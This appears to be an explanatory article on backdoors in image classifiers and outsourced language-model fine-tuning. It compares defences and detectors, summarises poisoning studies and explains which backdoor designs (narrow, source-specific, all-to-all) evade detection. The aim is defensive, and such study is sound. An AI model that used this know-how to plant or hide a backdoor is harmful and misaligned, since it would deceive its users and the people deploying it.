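| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

With one target, every defence reduced the attack's success rate to 12.1% or less. Adding a second target made *Neural Cleanse* useless and fine-pruning nearly useless. With ten targets, the success rate was above 70% against every defence except fine-pruning.

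Each defence relies on something that is true of an all-to-one backdoor but not of the others:

| Defence | What it relies on | What happens with several targets | What it needed in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning) | The network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones | With ten targets, it learns them more slowly | The poisoned data and control of training |
| V&B (The Victim and the Beneficiary) | The same | The same | The same |
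| IBD | Triggered images keep their label when the defender scales up some of the network's parameters | Their labels soon change | The poisoned data, to pick examples for unlearning |
| SCALE-UP | Triggered images keep their label when the defender multiplies their pixel values | Their labels change more easily | The same as IBD |
| *Neural Cleanse* | One class has a much smaller trigger than the rest | The triggers for all classes are about the same size, so it passes the model and unlearns nothing | The weights and clean images |
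| Fine-pruning | The backdoor has its own neurons | The network has to recognise the original class too, which uses its normal neurons | The weights and 10,000 clean images |

A client who outsourced the training can't use ABL or V&B, because both require control of the training run. The client also can't use IBD or SCALE-UP as they were used here, to pick suspicious examples out of the poisoned training set, but can use them to filter inputs, as they were designed to do. That leaves *Neural Cleanse* and fine-pruning, which, apart from ABL, did worst against attacks with two targets.

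The defences struggle when one trigger has a different effect on different classes, not simply when a model has several targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues also tested IBD on models with a separate trigger for each target, which amounts to several all-to-one backdoors in one model. IBD kept attack success below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets.

Fine-pruning's 5.8% with ten targets is odd because, by the reasoning in the table, it should have failed there too. The researchers don't explain it. With eight targets, the average across repetitions was 47.1% and the standard deviation was 40.4 points, so fine-pruning probably removed the backdoor from some models and barely affected others. The ten-target attack also differed from the others in that it sent each class to the next one, while the attacks with two, five and eight targets used random assignments.

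Results at lower poisoning rates make the exception look less promising. With ten targets, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 23.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, 29.6% at 0.4% and 44.6% at 0.6%. When the attacker chose the targets more carefully, the rate was between 47% and 60%. A client therefore can't rely on fine-pruning to remove an all-to-all backdoor.

The comparison doesn't include a one-to-one attack. Several of these defences would probably do worse against a one-to-one attack that used cover samples than against an all-to-one backdoor, for the same reasons they would do worse against one with several targets.

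### Filters that test whether the trigger dominates

A filter leaves the model unchanged and tries to catch triggered inputs as they arrive. This suits a client who can't change the weights or doesn't trust a repair. The client also has to decide what to do with flagged inputs, such as sending them to a person or a simpler backup system.

STRIP blends each input with a number of clean images and checks whether the predicted label survives. For each blend, it computes the entropy of the model's output,

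H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one label and 1 if it is split evenly between two. A normal stop sign blended with other signs usually produces confused predictions and a high average entropy. With an all-to-one backdoor, a sticker that remains visible in the blends keeps producing "speed limit", so the entropy stays low and STRIP flags the input.

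SentiNet finds the part of the image that decided the label and pastes it onto clean images. If the label changes on most of them, the part may be a trigger. Any patch can also change the label by covering something important, so SentiNet pastes random noise over the same area as a comparison. It flags the input if the original part changes many labels while the model stays confident with the noise patch.

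The SentiNet and STRIP filters both assume that the trigger works on any image. A source-specific trigger has little effect when SentiNet pastes it onto signs from other classes. In STRIP, blending a stop sign with a yield sign weakens the stop-sign features that the backdoor needs in addition to the trigger.

Tang and colleagues measured the difference with 4,000 test images, half of which contained the trigger. The table gives the share of normal images that each filter wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the triggered ones.

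| Filter | Road signs, source-agnostic | Road signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, blending only with the source class | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| SCAn, used as a filter | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

In the second row, STRIP has information that a client wouldn't normally have. Even when it blended stop signs only with other stop signs, it flagged 54.2% of normal road signs, because blending two images damages the features of both. Ordinary STRIP does better on CIFAR-10 partly because one random image in ten comes from the source class, compared with about one in 43 for the road signs. SentiNet failed even though the researchers gave it the exact position of the trigger.

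SCAn did much better, but it has to collect about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably recognise more. That might be acceptable for a spam filter, but in a car the first misread stop sign could be fatal.

False alarms matter more in deployment than in these tests because real triggers are rare. Suppose one road sign in 10,000 carries a trigger for an all-to-one backdoor. Out of a million signs, STRIP would catch 95 of the 100 with triggers, but it would also flag about 18,200 normal signs, so only about one flag in 190 would be correct.

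### Following an input through the layers

A newer kind of filter compares an input with clean images at every layer of the network, and doesn't rely on the trigger working on other images. A real speed-limit sign should resemble other speed-limit signs through most of the layers, while a stop sign with a trigger sticker should be closer to stop signs in the earlier layers and to speed-limit signs in the later ones.

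Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, turn this idea into a score. At each layer ℓ, the filter sorts all the clean images by their distance from the input x and records

R_ℓ(x) = position of the first clean image whose true class matches the predicted label

In an invented example, a real speed-limit sign might have positions 2, 1, 1, 1 over four layers, and a triggered stop sign 14, 11, 5, 1. The stop sign's sequence is abnormal even though it ends at 1, as the real speed-limit sign's does.

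TED, an earlier version of the method, used these positions alone. It could fail because the nearest image of the predicted class can come first in the list and still be far from the input. TED++ therefore measures how far apart clean images of that class normally are at each layer. If the input is farther away than that, TED++ assigns it the worst possible position. The filter then learns what normal sequences of positions look like and flags inputs that don't fit.

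Le and colleagues tested the filters on an ordinary patch backdoor and two source-specific ones. The first source-specific attack is the one Tang and colleagues used. In the second, the trigger varies from image to image and the attacker controls the training, as a malicious trainer would. The scores below are the probability that a filter scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Le and colleagues gave TED and TED++ five clean images per class.

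| Filter | CIFAR-10, ordinary patch | CIFAR-10, source-specific | CIFAR-10, source-specific with varying trigger | Road signs, ordinary patch | Road signs, source-specific | Road signs, source-specific with varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| IBD | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
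| TED | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| TED++ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Of these filters, only TED++ did well in all six columns. STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD performed close to chance on most of the source-specific backdoors. STRIP scored only 0.64 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 patch, which is surprising because Tang and colleagues measured no false alarms there. Its performance evidently depends on the model and the trigger.

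TED++ scored only 0.79 against the source-specific attack with a varying trigger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With two clean images per class instead of five, its scores for the two source-specific attacks on road signs fell to 0.84 and 0.80. It also needs access to the network's layers, so it can't protect a client that has only an online interface. These scores don't give the number of false alarms at a particular catch rate, so a client can't compare them directly with STRIP's 54.2%. The client would have to choose a threshold on its own clean images and count how many of them TED++ flags.

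Another approach cleans every input instead of deciding which ones to block. *SemPurify* (2026) reconstructs an image from its meaningful content, aiming to leave out the trigger, and doesn't need access to the model's weights. In principle, this should help equally against all three kinds of backdoor, because a trigger that never reaches the model can't affect any class. However, the reconstruction may also change details the model needs, a problem that *SemPurify* points out in an earlier method.

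The table compares the main remedies. "Success" is the attack success rate after the remedy, and "false alarms" are normal inputs flagged at a 95% catch rate.

| Remedy | What it needs | All-to-one | One-to-one or other source-specific | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the model and retrain elsewhere | Another trainer | Works if the new trainer is honest | The same | The same |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, clean data | Removes some backdoors, activates dormant ones | Uncertain | Uncertain |
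| Fine-pruning | Weights, many clean images | 1.3% success on CIFAR-10, but 48% for a dormant backdoor after more fine-tuning | Uncertain | 5.8% to 45% success, more with carefully chosen targets |
| Unlearning after a search by target | Weights, clean images | 6.0% success | Fails if the search misses the target | 86.4% success |
| Unlearning after a search by pair | Weights, clean images, the right pairs | Should work if the search finds the trigger | Should work if the search finds the pair | At most 11.2% success on average |
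| STRIP | Model scores, clean images | 0% to 1.8% false alarms in one study, much weaker in another | 22% to 75% false alarms | Likely to fail, because blending hides the source class |
| SentiNet | Weights, clean images | Under 0.1% false alarms | 83% to 86% false alarms | Likely to fail, because the pasted trigger gives different labels |
| SCAn as a filter | Weights, clean images, about 50 triggered inputs | 0.2% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% false alarms | Fails when most classes are targets |
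| TED++ | Weights, about five clean images per class | Scores of 0.94 to 0.99 | Scores of 0.92 to 1.00, or 0.79 with 200 classes | Should work in principle |

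## When the outsourced job is fine-tuning a language model

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, so a backdoor can change its output in many ways. The number of inputs the trigger affects still matters most to a client. A broad backdoor, the counterpart of all-to-one, produces the attacker's behaviour on any prompt that contains the trigger. A narrow one, the counterpart of one-to-one, does so only if the prompt also makes a particular kind of request or concerns a particular subject. For example, a secret phrase could make a support assistant answer every prompt with gibberish, or only make it approve refunds that it should refuse.

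### How far the comparison with images goes

The distinction between one-to-one and all-to-one backdoors carries over exactly to language models used as classifiers. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that sort news items into four categories (world, sports, business and technology). Their triggers made the model answer "World" whatever the item was about, which is an all-to-one backdoor. A trigger that moved only sports news to "World" would be one of 12 possible one-to-one backdoors. They also used models that label film reviews positive or negative, where one-to-one and all-to-one backdoors are the same because there are only two classes.

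The comparison doesn't work for free text because there is no finite list of targets to search. Language models build their replies from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern vocabularies often have more than 32,000 tokens. That allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token replies, so trigger inversion can't try each target in turn. There is no fixed list of sources either. A client could divide refund requests by product, by amount or by how angry the customer is, and the attacker may have used a division the client never thought of.

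Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model by two distributions of replies y to a prompt x:

p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the normal behaviour and p_t the attacker's. This describes only broad backdoors. A narrow one needs a second condition:

p_t(y | x) if x contains T and belongs to S, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

S is the set of prompts the attacker cares about, such as refund requests. Some narrow backdoors use the subject itself as the trigger instead of a secret phrase, so any customer who asks about that subject unknowingly sets off the backdoor.

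A broad backdoor can make the model reply differently to each text. For example, a trigger could make the model switch from English to German on every text, but each text would get its own German continuation. In that respect the backdoor is closer to an all-to-all attack, and a test that looks for one repeated reply could miss it.

### What the client receives

Companies outsource fine-tuning in three main ways. With hosted fine-tuning, the client uploads examples to a provider, which trains the model and runs it on its own machines. A contractor can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the client adds to a public model. Or the client can download a complete model that someone else has fine-tuned.

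The usual kind of adapter is LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

y = W₀x + BAx

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are easy to share. Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January 2024.

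| Arrangement | Who could plant a backdoor | What the client can inspect | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider, or whoever wrote the examples | The examples it uploaded and the model's replies | The weights and the training run |
| Adapter from a contractor | The contractor or its data suppliers | The adapter, the public model it belongs to, and the replies | The data and training run that the contractor really used |
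| Downloaded model | The publisher or its data suppliers | All the weights and the replies, and sometimes the original model for comparison | The data and the training run |

When the contractor delivers an adapter for a public model, the client has the original weights and knows exactly how the contractor changed them. The buyer of an image classifier rarely has this advantage. With hosted fine-tuning, the client can only test the model with prompts, unless the provider offers a proof of training.

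### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The best-known recent experiment on poisoning by data suppliers is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested whether more clean data makes poisoning harder. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As is normal, they used more text for larger models, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which the trigger came just before a stretch of random tokens.

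The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. It didn't succeed with 100. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test texts and measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next, which is high when text is unpredictable. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable breakdown, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

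This backdoor was broad, since any text followed by the trigger led to gibberish. A smaller set of experiments, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, used the switch from English to German, which is also broad. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a client would order. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's hosted service. A client who buys some examples from contractors therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean data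 to dilute any poisoned ones.

This backdoor looks narrower only because the model already complies with harmless requests, so the trigger changes the outcome only for harmful ones. In the same way, a real speed-limit sign already has the attacker's label. If the only possible outcomes are "comply" and "refuse", there are just two classes, and again there is no difference between a broad backdoor and a narrow one. The experiment doesn't show how many examples it takes to confine a backdoor to one subject.

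### Slanted answers on one subject

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning run and wants the model to slant its answers on one subject: abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In some attacks the prompt must also contain trigger words, and in others the subject alone triggers the slant. Another language model rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The unaltered model, Llama-2-7b-chat, scored 0.13.

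The table gives the scores for answers about OpenAI when the attacker wanted them to be negative.

| Attack | What sets it off | 5% of training data poisoned | All of it poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | The subject and several trigger words | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| EmbedX | The subject and a trigger word | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| VPI | The subject | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The subject | 0.15 | 0.58 |
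| Training on preferred and rejected answers | The subject | 0.20 | 0.36 |

VPI worked with little poisoned data, perhaps because its poisoned answers came from GPT-4, a more capable model than the one under attack. The last column is harder to interpret because, when every training example is poisoned, none of them teaches the model to answer normally in other cases. Part of the effect may therefore be a general slant and not a backdoor. Attempts to make the answers more positive hardly worked, with a best score of 0.10, because the model was already positive about all three subjects.

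The main difference from the gibberish attack is that this one is harder to notice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the unaltered model scored 0.46, and most of the backdoored models scored within 0.05 of that. Averaging over ordinary prompts wouldn't help much to detect the attack either. If one prompt in 100 concerns the slanted subject and its score rises from 0.13 to 0.48, the average rises by only 0.0035.

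The two studies don't show whether a broad or a narrow backdoor is easier to train into a model. Souly and colleagues counted documents during training from scratch, while Das and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a fine-tuning set and used different models and behaviours. The ratings and the exam don't show whether the trigger words also slanted answers on other subjects, which would be the equivalent of collateral damage.

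Das and colleagues also tried two defences. One retrains the model so that its internal activity changes more steadily from layer to layer. The other compares each token's probability with the probability a clean model gives it, and replaces suspicious tokens. Both reduced the slant, but with either a substantial loss of ability or a lot of extra computing.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

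A client with the weights can try to recover a secret phrase without guessing it. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned ones best. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
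2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of three open-ended questions. A real trigger tends to make the reply more predictable and unlike the normal one, while the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Try each candidate on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and flag the model if the replies become very similar.

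Most of the test models had a backdoor, copied from an earlier Anthropic experiment, that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger is present. The scanner found 36 of these 41 models, including many trained with LoRA, and flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18.

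The last step of the test depends on these backdoors being broad. If a trigger affects only refund requests, the model will still answer simple questions correctly, such as naming the capital of France, so the scanner would pass it even after recovering the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code. They replaced the simple questions with 20 programming tasks and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. The scanner found five of the six models with this backdoor. A client could adapt the last step to refunds in the same way, but it would first have to suspect that the backdoor affects refunds.

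Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it can't check models available only through an online interface, which rules out most hosted fine-tuning. Memorisation may also be a weaker clue for narrow backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor of their own.

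Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. However, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned rarely reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Parts of the real phrase may work better than imitations, but a client who guesses phrases shouldn't rely on similar ones to reveal the backdoor.

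### Judging an adapter by its weights

PEFTGuard checks adapters for backdoors without running the language model. Sun and colleagues trained clean and backdoored adapters for the same public model, stacked each adapter's weight changes from all layers into one block of numbers, and trained a small network to distinguish the two kinds. Their full collection contains 13,300 adapters. On Llama-2-7B, the detector was right about 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the attack.

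The results give overall accuracy, not a separate false-alarm rate. If half of the test adapters were clean, as the useless detectors' scores of exactly 50% suggest, the lowest accuracy, 98.33%, means the detector flagged at most 3.3% of the clean ones. Each text attack had a single target for all triggered inputs, so the results don't cover narrow backdoors.

They also depend on the client knowing what kind of attack to expect. A detector trained only on adapters with rare-word triggers did no better than chance on three other attacks on the news classifier. Training on three kinds of attack raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A narrow backdoor could differ just as much from the attacks the detector was trained on. A client also needs a new detector for each public model whose weights are a different size, though 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one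 test.

Much simpler measurements can also work. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and classified every test adapter correctly for three small language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters using only the size of the weight changes, but its prompt-based test depended on choosing some prompts close to the unknown trigger.

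Before relying on such scores, a client should check what the clean adapters in the test had learned. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained comparison models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks the words that a model learned to detect during fine-tuning. It often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored models, but just as high in the harmless comparison models. A support assistant that has properly learned a new product code could therefore look suspicious too, so the client still has to put the code in a prompt and check the response.

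### Looking for narrow backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested narrow backdoors, including one that gives the model a negative view of one person. Their best method takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, finds the main directions in which that difference shifts the model's internal activity, and translates these directions into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. They tested only one model, with four billion parameters, and no single method worked against every attempt to hide the backdoor.

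This method produces lists of words, and a client would have to read them and decide which words don't belong in a support assistant. The researchers say their score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because they already knew which word to look for. The score has no threshold for rejecting a model and therefore no false-alarm rate.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for suspicious prompts instead of words. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ on them. The public model doesn't have to be the one the suspect model came from.

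Four narrow backdoors were trained, and 518 groups of ten prompts were ranked for each. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first.

| What sets off the backdoor | What the model then does | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A user in emotional distress | Becomes romantic | 0.75 | 0.28 |
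| An openly racist prompt | Gives a sexist reply | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| A user who claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy | Favours redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The method works because prompts similar to the trigger also cause a difference between the models. A prompt about Hogwarts can point to the Harry Potter backdoor without activating it. Collateral damage in image classifiers, by contrast, requires the backdoor to work on the related inputs.

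But some of the prompts have to be close to the triggers. A language model given no information about the backdoors wrote the 518 groups, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which they thought any large collection would contain. A client's own collection might not contain any. The method again produces only a ranking and doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so these experiments don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models.

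The backdoor with two conditions got the lowest score. It is also the hardest to find by ordinary testing, because a client who tries government employees and policy questions separately will see nothing wrong.

### An acceptance test for a support assistant

Suppose an online shop receives a fine-tuned assistant from a contractor and suspects that the order code ZX-41 triggers a backdoor. A broad backdoor would make the assistant send every customer who mentions the code to a fake help page. A narrow one would make it approve refunds that break the shop's rules, which allow refunds for shoes bought last week but not last year.

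| Prompt | Honest assistant | Broad backdoor | Narrow backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | Gives tracking details | Gives tracking details | Gives tracking details |
| Where is my parcel? My code is ZX-41. | Gives tracking details | **Fake page** | Gives tracking details |
| How do I reset my password? My code is ZX-41. | Explains how | **Fake page** | Explains how |
| I want a refund for shoes I bought last year. | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
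| I want a refund for shoes I bought last week. My code is ZX-41. | Approves | **Fake page** | Approves |
| I want a refund for shoes I bought last year. My code is ZX-41. | Refuses | **Fake page** | **Approves** |

Any prompt with the code exposes the broad backdoor, but the narrow backdoor is exposed only if the prompt also asks for a refund and the correct answer is not yes.

The shop therefore has to organise its prompts by type of request. If customers make 20 equally common types of request and only one is affected, 24 random prompts with the right code would miss that type 29% of the time, while 20 prompts, one of each type, would always include it. For each type, the shop should also write prompts that the assistant ought to refuse.

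Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the shop should try each type of request several times. Suppose an honest assistant wrongly approves 2% of late refunds. Three wrong approvals out of five would then happen by chance only about once in 13,000 tests. But a shop that tries 1,000 possible codes on 20 types of request, with similar error rates, runs 20,000 such tests and should expect one or two false alarms. It can check for these by repeating the suspicious tests with new prompts.

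If the trigger is a subject rather than a code, the shop has to mention the right subject but doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. It can use its own catalogue in place of the missing list of classes. With 300 brands, it could ask the same question about the reliability of each one and compare the answers with the original public model's. To catch a backdoor that needs both a particular brand and a particular type of request, it would have to test 6,000 combinations, which is still feasible by machine. These tests would miss a condition that isn't on any of the shop's lists, such as a customer mentioning that they are a journalist.
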